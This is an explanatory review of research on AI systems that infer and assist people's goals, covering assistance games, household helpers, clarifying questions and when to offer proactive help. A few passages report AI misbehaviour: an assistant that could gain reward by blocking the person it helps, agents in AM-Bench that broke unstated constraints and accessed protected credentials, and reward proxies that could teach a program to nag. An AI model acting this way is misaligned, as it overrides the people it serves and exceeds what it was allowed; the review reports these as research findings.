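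They therefore defined a simpler problem. Before each of the recipient's actions, the helper offers one action by preparing it, for example by opening a door. If the action suits the recipient's goal, the recipient takes it and saves some effort. If not, the recipient does something else and loses nothing. A helper that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so the number of rejected offers measures how much worse the helper does because it doesn't know the goal.

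The short-sighted helper considers only the next action. It keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the recipient has done so far and offers the action that suits the goals with the highest combined initial probability. Fern and colleagues prove that every rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action suited goals holding at least half of it, the rejection rules out all those goals. If the offered action suited less than half, the action the recipient took instead also suited less than half, because the helper had offered the action with the most support. Only goals that fit the recipient's actual choice stay on the list, so less than half of the probability remains.

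If there are 1,000 equally likely goals, halving them nine times leaves fewer than two, so the recipient can reject at most nine offers, however long the task lasts. In general, the number of rejections can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. If some goals are likelier than others, the average number of rejections is at most the entropy of the goals, a measure of uncertainty that is lower when the goal is easier to guess.

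This result assumes that the recipient is competent without help, always accepts a good offer, loses nothing from a bad one, not even from being interrupted, and has a goal that is on the helper's list. If the recipient sometimes ignores good offers, a rejection no longer rules out any goal.

For more general problems, Fern and colleagues use a rule much like expected improvement. For each goal, the helper calculates how well things would go if it took an action now and knew the goal from then on, then averages the results across goals. In the hall with two doors, such a helper would know when to wait. But it would never have a reason to ask a question or move to a better viewpoint, because it always expects to know the goal after the next step.

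Fern and colleagues tested two versions of this rule with twelve computer science students. In one game, the students fetched wood, food or gold from a grid of 49 squares and had to open a door before every move, unless the helper had already opened the right one. Compared with the fewest actions the students would have needed alone, the two versions saved 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and a helper that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Both versions fell further short of the helper that knew the goal than "nearly as well" suggests, because the mathematical result limits the number of mistakes, and even a few mistakes are a large share of the moves on a short trip across a small grid. Some students also took the same route every time, whichever door was open.

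In simulations of this game, a helper that looked further ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but took about 80 times as long to choose an action. In a cooking game with eight recipes, looking ahead made almost no difference. The version that acted more readily saved the students 64% of their actions, compared with 54% for the version that tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others. But Fern and colleagues did not let the helper pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could take them out again. The advantage of acting early might have disappeared if the helper had been able to spoil the dish.

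### Hundreds of goals in a household

The rule requires a list of goals, and a household has too many to check one by one at every step. The 2021 test Watch-And-Help avoided this problem by first showing the helper a recording of the whole task. The helper worked out the goal from the recording and then helped someone achieve the same goal in another home. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removed the recording, so the helper has to infer the goal while the recipient is already setting a table or filling a dishwasher. The 661 possible goals differ in the objects, their number and where they should go.

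NOPA uses a neural network to propose 20 goals that fit what has changed in the home so far. For each goal, a planning program predicts the recipient's next 15 steps. NOPA drops a goal as soon as the recipient does something that isn't in the predicted plan. When no goals are left or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 new ones, which can include goals that were dropped earlier. This is a simple form of particle filter, a method that represents uncertainty with a changing set of samples.

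The helper then considers every change that occurs in any of these plans or goals, such as a plate reaching the table or the recipient's hands. It chooses the one with the highest value:

value = P(needed) × steps saved − helper's steps − penalty for disturbing the home

P(needed) is the share of samples that include the change. The steps saved are the recipient's steps minus the helper's, or zero if the helper would be slower. If bringing a plate would take the recipient 20 steps and the helper 6, and 90% of the samples include it, the value is 0.9 × (20 − 6) − 6 = 6.6 before the penalty. If only 40% of the samples include it, the value is −0.4, and the helper is better off doing something else. The penalty also gives the helper a reason to return things that turn out not to be needed.

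Suppose the recipient has picked up two forks and could be setting either the kitchen table or the coffee table. The helper's sampled goals differ on which table it is, but all of them require plates. The helper therefore hands over two plates and lets the recipient put them on the right table.

With a program as the recipient, NOPA sped up the work more than any other helper that had to infer the goal. A helper that drew goals at random and looked for the step most of them shared did badly, unlike the helper in the keys-and-doors test that treated every goal as equally likely. The results may differ because a few goals can share a door, while hundreds of household goals have little in common. NOPA also beat a helper that acted on the network's single best guess. That helper updated its guess at every step, so sticking with an early guess can't explain its poorer results. But it also lacked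 NOPA's check of proposals against the recipient's actions, and that check alone improved performance considerably.

Puig and colleagues also had ten people control the recipient in 40 trials, either alone or with one of three helpers. NOPA again did best, and it did not perform significantly differently with people than with the program. Since this comparison covered only ten household tasks, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Later researchers have kept NOPA's method of choosing actions, and *MindZero* (2026) combines it with a new way of inferring goals.

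### Choosing among kinds of help

A helper can also use expected improvement to compare different kinds of help, such as doing a job, handing over a tool, giving advice or fetching someone else. Suppose that putting the plates on the right table saves the recipient 10 steps, putting them on the wrong one adds 6, and handing them to the recipient saves 7 whichever table is right. If the tables are equally likely, putting the plates on one of them saves 2 steps on average, so handing them over is better. The helper should put them on a table itself only when it is more than about 81% sure which table is right. Doing the whole job generally requires the most knowledge of the goal, while handing over a tool lets the recipient supply the knowledge the helper lacks.

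Advice requires more knowledge of the recipient. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats advice as an action that affects the world only through the recipient's decisions. The helper has to predict those decisions without knowing exactly what the recipient wants or which biases they have. Advice takes little effort to give, but it is useless if the recipient doesn't believe it or can't act on it. Cao and colleagues note that Watch-And-Help and NOPA give both agents the same abilities. When abilities are equal, doing a household job for someone can save time but can't achieve anything they couldn't have achieved alone.

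A helper that passes on information also has to choose what to mention. The household assistant in *GOMA* (2024) may be fetching a plate and a fork while the person is looking for a water glass. The study compared it with an assistant that told people about objects at random, and the twelve participants were asked whether each assistant communicated more than necessary. Too much talk burdens the recipient in a way that a count of steps doesn't measure. Gureckis points out that a helper that works to make things easier for someone else has to know what that person really values. For example, someone who is learning to cook may not want dinner made as quickly as possible.

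Fetching someone else is useful when the helper can see that something is wrong but can't fix it. The helper needs to know who can fix it and how long they will take to come. None of the systems above has this option, because their designers gave them a fixed list of actions. Choosing from such a list is ordinary planning once the helper can predict what each action will do for the recipient. Coming up with the options is part of what Bridgers and Gweon call means inference, and the expected-improvement rule doesn't cover it. People also have to come up with options when they pursue their own goals, but a helper's options must suit what someone else can do and would accept.

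### Dividing up shared work

When two agents make a meal together, both know the goal, but each has to find out which part the other is doing. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) programmed agents to do this without talking, in kitchens modeled on the game *Overcooked*, using a method they call Bayesian Delegation. Each agent considers every possible division of labor, including those in which both work on the same subtask. It first assigns higher probability to divisions that would get the work done quickly, then updates the probabilities by inverse planning as it watches everyone move.

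At every step, the agent acts on the most likely division of subtasks instead of averaging over all possible divisions. This makes sense when agents mainly need to settle on the same division, and a wrong guess does little harm because the agent can revise it at the next step. If the most likely division gives the agents different subtasks, each plans its own route around the others. If they share a subtask, each imagines a single planner controlling everyone working on it, then does its own part of that plan. The agents can discover this way, for example, that they should pass things across a counter.

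| Two agents of the same kind | Average steps | Share of subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% |
| Never updates its initial beliefs | 37.6 | 95% |
| Starts with all divisions equally likely | 50.4 | 94% |
| Does what it can finish fastest, ignoring the other | 71.1 | 57% |
| Never works on the same subtask as the other | 71.6 | 61% |

Agents that refused to share a subtask did badly because some subtasks required both agents. If only one agent can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife, neither can chop a tomato alone. Agents that never learned from the other's movements were almost as fast as those using the full method, Bayesian Delegation. Two copies of a program usually start with the same assumptions about who should do what, so they have little to learn about each other. Those assumptions would be less reliable with an unfamiliar partner.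 Wang and colleagues report that Bayesian Delegation was also the best of these methods when paired with agents of another kind.

These meals are over within 100 steps. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues ask what would have to change for collaborations that last months or years, such as those between scientists. In such collaborations, new considerations keep coming up that nobody could have listed in advance, and existing models of planning would need far more computation than people can manage. Partners may not agree on a goal at the start, and they invent words that only they understand. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may cope by building small, rough models of each other and revising them constantly, but present this as a direction for research.

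They also ask how partners judge whether a collaboration was worthwhile, since people may care whether it was fair, respectful or fun as well as whether the work got done. Expected improvement can include these things if someone can quantify them. It is harder to apply when the goal changes. If two scientists set out to answer one question and end up answering a better one that neither would have thought of alone, their collaboration can't be compared with reaching that goal alone.

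## Asking questions and learning the goal during the work

Scientists who work together for years spend much of that time explaining themselves and asking each other what they mean. Most of the artificial helpers described so far do neither. CLIPS can't ask what an instruction means, and Fern and colleagues' helper never has a reason to ask. These helpers also treat the recipient mainly as someone to observe. But people who want help usually want the helper to understand what they want, and will point, explain or slow down to make that easier.

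### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models both sides of this exchange as what researchers now call an assistance game. The game is a Markov decision process with two agents, a person and a robot. The reward depends on a quantity θ (theta), which represents what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start. The robot starts with only a prior probability distribution over θ, which the person also knows. At every step, both agents see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other has done. They then receive the same reward, calculated with the true θ.

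The robot gains from learning θ because its reward depends on θ, and the person gains from teaching because the robot's actions affect the person's reward. Neither needs a separate incentive. The robot in an assistance game has a second-order goal, in that it wants the person to get what they want. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it wants that person to have coffee, whereas a robot that simply copied the goal would want coffee itself.

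Fern and colleagues' model treats the recipient as part of the environment, so the recipient has no reason to teach the helper. In an assistance game, the person may accept a small loss to show the helper what she prefers. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth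 between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The researchers found the same pattern in a simulation where a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then acts alone. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after a demonstration designed to be informative than after one that simply collected the most reward. It learned best when it expected the person to be moderately reliable rather than perfect, which corresponds to a middling β in inverse planning. The person in the simulation was a program, but the players in Kumar and Steyvers' block-moving game also seem to have chosen informative moves. The best joint strategy also assumes that both agents can agree on it beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic because nobody can program the person.

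### Learning first or learning on the way

In an assistance game, a single policy covers both learning what the person wants and acting on it. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history. In a 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for this approach over the simpler design of first finding out what the person wants, through questions or demonstrations, and then planning for it.

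Suppose a helper is preparing a dinner while the host waits for a phone call that will settle how many guests are coming. The helper can wash the plates in the meantime, since it will need them however many come. It can ask which table to use when it is about to carry the plates, and it never needs to ask about the napkins if the host is folding them. A helper that had to ask everything at the start would bother the host about the napkins and still not learn the number of guests, because the host doesn't know it yet. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* similarly argues that an adviser that learns while it works can reduce its uncertainty about the person's wishes and biases where they affect its own decisions.

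After the learning phase, a two-phase helper must act on what it has already learned. In the two-phase version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot then does best by acting as though θ equaled its average estimate. One practical advantage of separating learning from action is that someone can inspect the learned goal before a machine acts on it.

### What an answer is worth

A helper can work out the value of a question with the same expected improvement it uses to choose among actions:

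value of asking = expected improvement with the answer − expected improvement without it − cost of asking

In the example of the plates and two tables, taking the plates to the right table saves the recipient 10 steps, taking them to the wrong one adds 6, and handing them over saves 7. A helper that asks and gets a true answer always saves the recipient 10 steps.

| Probability of the likelier table | Best action without asking | Expected steps saved without asking | Value of the answer before the cost |
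|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hand over the plates | 7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | Hand over the plates | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | Put them on the likelier table | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | Put them on the likelier table | 9.84 | 0.16 |

If the interruption is as bad for the recipient as 2 extra steps, the helper should ask whenever the probability is below 0.875. The helper is much less uncertain at 0.8 than at 0.5, but the answer is just as valuable, because handing over the plates is equally useful in both cases.

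An answer is worth nothing if it would not change what the helper does, however uncertain the helper is. If the recipient is standing between the tables, so that handing over the plates saves 10 steps either way, the helper has no reason to ask. Asking is also pointless if the tables are equally likely and the answer is right only 80% of the time, because the helper would expect to save 6.8 steps by following the answer, compared with 7 by handing over the plates without asking. But if the helper has five loads for the same table, one reliable answer is worth 15 steps instead of 3. A helper that plans over the whole task, as in an assistance game, takes these later uses into account.

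### Building a house without seeing the blueprint

The first assistance games were tiny. In Woodward, Finn and Hausman's *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two agents moved around a grid and only one of them knew which kind of object to collect. In one version, the assistant learned the task from its partner and ended up doing nearly all the collecting.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a far larger assistance game in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house laid over the building site, but the assistant sees only the site and what the person does there. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Both players gain a point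 for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change. The assistant needs to know little about the goal to help dig out the foundation, but a lot to help add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they have led to reward. Most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. After many adjustments, the best version built 7% of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant can gain by stopping the person from placing blocks.

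The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs: the probable block at each position in the finished house, the person's probable next action, promising actions for the assistant, and an estimate of the reward still to come. A search program uses these to simulate many possible continuations, scoring each block by its average reward over the goals that are still possible. During training, the assistant plays many games with a simulated person. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions better match the actual house and the person's actual actions, and its suggested actions better match those the search selected.

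Working alone, the simulated person finished 71% of the house with 200 building actions. When AssistanceZero helped, the two finished 80%, the person took 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. The assistant did equally well when the researchers switched off its search after training.

The quality of the assistant depended a lot on the simulated person used to train it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of this simulated person. Those that only maximized reward built faster than real people, predicted their actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. Versions that imitated 18 recorded games by five people predicted well but built too slowly. A combination, which searches for rewarding actions but favors human-like ones, matched people's pace and generally produced the best assistants.

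The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways similar to those commonly used for language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when confident, much as code-completion programs do. The other was also trained to imitate a human expert who had acted as the assistant.

| Assistant | House finished | Simulated person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
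|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | not applicable |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and then they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of AssistanceZero's useful behaviors were responses to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

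This is good evidence that a helper can learn a complicated goal while working on it. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because the expert data came from only nine games, while AssistanceZero's practice was limited only by the researchers' computing power. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test training on human ratings of the assistant's behavior, the more usual last step for language models, because they found this method hard to apply to single moves in the game. The assistant also could not ask questions, so it could only build something and see whether the person left it standing.

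### Objections to assistance games

Real people often don't know what they want or act on it sensibly, although assistance games assume that they do. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning which of several options they like by trying them. A robot that allowed for this learning helped most of them, but one that assumed they already knew what they liked and erred only at random could leave them worse off than having no robot.

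Defenders can reply that the model works with any description of the person that predicts their behavior, and that AssistanceZero's description came largely from recordings. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* describes an assistant that infers a person's biases during the work, so nobody has to measure them in advance. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone does not reveal which parts of it are mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues could avoid this problem because they had given each player the blueprint, so they knew what the player was supposed to want.

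The helper also needs a source for its prior over goals. AssistanceZero trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so its prior was roughly right. A helper whose prior leaves out the true goal may become certain of a wrong one. It will then stop asking questions, because it calculates that the answers would have no value. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to directly harmful help, and proposes a method that does without one. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a large collection of written task descriptions as the prior. This would be much broader than a set of houses, but could still omit what a particular person wants.

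Researchers have made the most progress on the objection about computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best joint strategy is equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent, in which the robot needs nothing from the past beyond its current beliefs about θ. This makes the problem exponentially easier than general planning for two agents with private information, but it can still be very hard. AssistanceZero uses approximations, with no guarantee that its strategy is the best one. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) guarantee a limit on how far a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly can fall behind the best joint strategy. Their model has a finite list of possible preferences. According to *More Than Irrational* (2025), standard planning methods often struggle with the number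 of possibilities when the helper also has to track what a person misremembers or wrongly believes.

### Whether language models notice that something is missing

Unlike AssistanceZero, a language model can ask questions in plain words, and it often has reason to. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to class between 16% and over 50% of the questions in several common test sets as underspecified. The title question, which comes from a standard test set, doesn't specify which championship, which year or what counts as rich. Models answered more of the underspecified questions correctly once the missing details were added.

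*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find out what a person wants over a conversation. GPT-4o plays a traveler who needs, for example, a flight and a hotel, and has several preferences for each. When the model being tested asks about one of these preferences, the traveler reveals it indirectly, such as by mentioning a packed schedule instead of asking for a direct flight. If the conversation makes no progress for a while, the traveler volunteers a preference. For each part of the trip, the model then chooses from a list with one best option (scored 1), three other acceptable ones (0.8) and many bad ones (0).

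| Model | Score with one choice | Score with several choices | Preferences found by asking (one choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.67 | 24% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.61 | 26% |

Scores roughly doubled when the models could suggest several options and were scored on the best one. GPT-4o scored 0.71 although it found only 13% of the preferences by asking. A long list of suggestions leaves the recipient to choose among them. Claude 4 Sonnet found slightly more preferences than the others but did not choose better, so asking well and using the answers seem to be partly separate abilities.

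Newer models have replaced all three. The traveler was a program that revealed its preferences gradually but never changed them, so UserBench does not measure whether a model can adapt to someone who changes their mind. Such a test would also need a way to tell whether the model's own suggestions had caused the change.

More recently, for *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. One version gave complete instructions. In the others, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were ambiguous or missing. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with information and tools. An agent succeeded if it finished the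 intended task and kept to the intended constraints, including any it had not been told about.

Agents that asked a question got no reply. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result when given the complete instructions.

| Instructions | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered the agents' questions |
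|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The success rates understate how well the agents did, because an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. The estimates that correct for this are still less than half the success rate with complete instructions. In three of the harnesses, agents asked in only 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete instructions, and in the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 27%. The harness affected how often agents asked more than the model did, so a model's tendency to ask doesn't depend only on its training. The two GPT models did best with complete instructions and worst, on average, with incomplete ones.

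Agents asked more often when they had no goal than when a constraint was missing, probably because they can't proceed without a goal but can finish a job without noticing that a constraint is missing. When constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks and broke a constraint in every task they completed. Nobody had told them about these constraints, which partly excuses them, but some of the constraints protected credentials, and a careful human assistant would probably have asked before opening those.

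*Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that in software tasks, extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, and the answers can fill the model's input with irrelevant material. Some newer tests therefore measure both unnecessary questions and failures to ask. HiL-Bench penalizes both, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns ordinary test questions into conversations in which the model gets missing facts only by requesting them, so a tester can see which facts it failed to request.

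Telling a model to ask questions doesn't solve the problem alone. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask either did so for every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng instead reward a question by how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This reward resembles the value of an answer in the plates example, but it measures progress towards a correct response and leaves out the person's effort in replying.

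A model can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies programs that write research reports, counts this separately from asking and from not noticing the gap in the request. If the model says at the start that it takes "the championship" to mean English football's second division, a person who meant something else can correct it, and a person who meant that loses no time. This works well for a report, which the model can rewrite, but it is little use if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting the person's files.

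## Anticipating needs and deciding when to step in

People can ask for help only with problems they know about. A woman who doesn't notice she has dropped her wallet in the street won't ask anyone to pick it up, so a helper has to act without a request. Researchers call this proactive help, and it takes two capacities. One is predicting what someone will need, or recognizing a need they haven't noticed. The other is judging whether this is a good moment to step in. Someone who notices that a stranger has dropped a glove, but shouts about it across a silent concert hall, has only the first capacity.

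### Accidents the adult has not noticed

In most experiments on helping in toddlers, the adult shows that something is wrong, for example by reaching for an object. In *Young children proactively remedy unnoticed accidents*, Warneken (2013) removed these signs. Children aged 21 to 31 months were busy with something of their own when an adult dropped an object, either on purpose or without noticing. The children helped significantly more often when the adult hadn't noticed, and older children helped more than younger ones.

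In a second experiment, the adult never noticed the accident. The groups differed only in how the adult had responded to earlier accidents, so children had to use those responses to infer whether the adult would want the object back. Two-year-olds again helped more when the adult would want it back. In that group, 33% of children picked up the object at least once at 22 months, 50% at 25 months and 75% at 28 months, according to *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (Aime, Broesch and colleagues, 2017).

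Aime and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 19 children on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu where families grow their own food and the villages have no electricity. A local woman tidied cans and papers into a basin. When a can fell with a crash, she either picked it up and complained that she had dropped it, or said she didn't need it. Later, more cans rolled off the table while she carried on tidying, and the child had less than five seconds to react to each. Five of the ten children who had seen her pick up a can helped at least once, four by picking up a can and one by pointing, while none of the nine who had heard her say she didn't need it helped. The four who picked up a can may partly have been copying her, but they mostly handed it to her, which she had not demonstrated.

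When the woman later dropped a crayon and reached for it, eight of the ten children helped, including four who had done nothing about the cans. These four were evidently willing to help her, so they may not have realized earlier that she needed the cans. But the crayon always came second, when the children had known her for longer, and ten children is a very small sample.

A helper can also act before anything has gone wrong. Warneken (2015), in *Precocious Prosociality*, describes experiments in which 18-month-olds showed an adult where an object was before she looked in the wrong place, or warned her about a bucket containing something unpleasant. They gave the warning selectively when she wrongly believed the bucket held what she wanted. To do this, they would have to predict what she was about to do, although researchers still disagree about whether children this young understand false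 beliefs.

These experiments do little to test whether children can judge when to help. The woman on Tanna lost nothing if a child handed her a can while she was tidying, and Aime and colleagues had checked beforehand that every child was willing to interrupt her when she seemed busy. Warneken acknowledges that outside the laboratory, toddlers who try to help sometimes get in the way of adults who want to finish a job.

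### Horvitz's rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a rule for software that can act without being asked. The program estimates the probability p that the user wants a particular service. Each possible action has two values, one if the user wants the service and one if they don't. The program averages the two values for each action, weighting them by p and 1 − p, and takes the action with the highest average. The table shows this with invented values.

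| Option | Value if help is wanted | Value if it is not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5p |
| Ask | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5p |
| Act | 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |

Waiting has positive value when the person doesn't want help, because they can work in peace. Asking is less useful than helping immediately when the person wants help, but less annoying when they don't. If p is the probability that the person wants help, waiting and asking are equally good when 0.5 − 0.5p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.3. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.2 + 0.5p = 2p − 1, which gives p = 0.8. The program should therefore wait when p is below 0.3, ask when it is between 0.3 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

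Now suppose the person is concentrating, so that any interruption, whether a question or an action, carries an extra cost.

| Extra cost of interrupting | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| 0.2 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| 0.4 | below 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| 0.75 | below 0.9 | never | above 0.9 |

The upper threshold stays at 0.8 at first because asking and acting interrupt the person equally, so a higher penalty for interrupting doesn't affect the choice between them. As the penalty rises, asking becomes less attractive relative to waiting, and once the penalty reaches 0.5, asking is never the best option. A helper that always asks when in doubt is therefore poorly suited to helping someone who is concentrating hard.

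Other circumstances move the thresholds differently. Horvitz notes that unwanted action is worse when the user is deeply focused on something else. If the value of unwanted action falls from −1 to −2 and everything else stays the same, the program should act only above 0.88. He also notes that a rushed user loses more by not getting wanted help. If the value of waiting when the user wants help falls from 0 to −0.5, the program should start asking at 0.2.

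The rule compares the options at a single moment, but the helper can also wait and help a little later. With an interruption cost of 0.75 and p at 0.9, acting now is worth only 0.05. If the interruption cost will fall to zero in a minute, when the person finishes a paragraph, acting then is worth 0.8, minus whatever the delay loses. The helper should therefore wait a minute, even though it is almost sure that the person wants help.

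Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a program that scanned people's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut learned to estimate p from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz also measured how long people spent on a message before turning to the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user didn't answer its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. Users could set the two thresholds directly, so they didn't have to assign a numerical value to being interrupted. Horvitz does not report whether people got more done with LookOut than without it.

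*PRISM* (2026), a recent version of the rule, separates the two capacities more clearly. Its program estimates both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept it now. A programmer whose automated tests have just failed may well need help, but won't welcome it while editing a sensitive configuration file. The program offers help if the probability of acceptance is above a threshold, which depends on the probability of need and on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed need. It does more reasoning only when the decision is close.

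### Why there is no agreed measure of good timing

*When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, builds on the same principle that a helper should intervene only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected disruption. It divides the problem into five layers: signals, decision, action, memory and evaluation. For glasses that might remind a cook about a pan on the stove, the signals are what the camera and microphone pick up. The decision is whether to speak now, and the action is what to say or display. Memory might include the cook's dismissal of the last reminder, and evaluation determines whether the reminder was worth the interruption.

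Two groups of researchers have worked on this problem but rarely cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, the first group studied when people can be interrupted and how much interruptions disrupt them, but it had no software that could do much to help them. The second group, active since 2024, has capable language models but studies the downsides of stepping in only piecemeal. Some of its work penalizes false alarms, while other work considers mental effort, rudeness or computing. An finds no work that combines these factors.

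An thinks evaluation is the field's main obstacle. Health apps can learn when to send a prompt because they have a recognized short-term outcome. An app that encourages walking, for example, can randomly decide whether to send a prompt at a given moment and then count the person's steps over the next half hour. A general assistant might remind someone of a deadline, correct a figure or suggest a restaurant, and no single outcome measures how much all three help. Reinforcement learning therefore has no shared, validated reward for good timing.

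The obvious substitutes have drawbacks. A program rewarded whenever someone accepts an offer could learn to make only safe, trivial offers, and one rewarded for being used could learn to nag. When a program stays silent, nobody finds out whether the person would have welcomed help, unless it sometimes speaks at random, as the health app does. An proposes a benchmark that includes an explicit penalty for interrupting, and shows on 131.5 hours of labeled material that the benchmark's scores can distinguish between policies. We don't yet know whether people would agree with the scores.

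### How often assistants would interrupt for nothing

Tests of proactive assistants need some record of when a person wanted help. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the moments when people chose to use an AI tool. Volunteers, mostly students, let a program take a screenshot of their computer every second for a total of more than 500 hours. This produced 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI tool. Models were given the previous five minutes and had to predict whether the person needed help now. The researchers chose the other test moments to resemble those in which people sought help, so that a model couldn't succeed just by detecting that someone was idle.

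| Model, without extra training | Offered help when the person sought it | Offered help when the person did not | Share of its offers that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 97.0% | 91% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 86% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 93.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7% | 71% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 52% | 39.2% |

The third column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which together imply that people wanted help in half of the test moments. Most of these models recognized nearly every need because they offered help nearly all the time. Their F1 scores, which combine hits and false alarms into one number, were between 66.7% and 69.7%. A program that always offered help would also have scored 66.7%. A figure such as the 66.47% that *HALO* (2026) cites for an influential earlier system is therefore hard to interpret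 without knowing how often people in that test wanted help.

People probably need help less often in ordinary work than in the test. If they wanted help at a quarter of all moments and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave false alarms at the same rate as in the test, about two thirds of its offers would be unwanted. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since the test left out the easy moments.

Training on 741 examples from real users raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 57.3% to about 74.0%. The same number of examples written by a language model raised it only to 62.1%. People tend to use AI tools in bursts separated by long gaps, and the model-written examples lacked this pattern.

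The models identified the kind of help people wanted in fewer than 40% of cases. Tang and colleagues conclude that it is easier to know when to help than how, but the comparison is unfair because a model that guesses is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and much less often when it chooses among many kinds of help. Turning to an AI tool is also an imperfect sign of wanting to be interrupted. Someone about to type a question may prefer to finish it, and other people might have welcomed help they never thought to ask for. All five models were also well behind the best available by late 2026.

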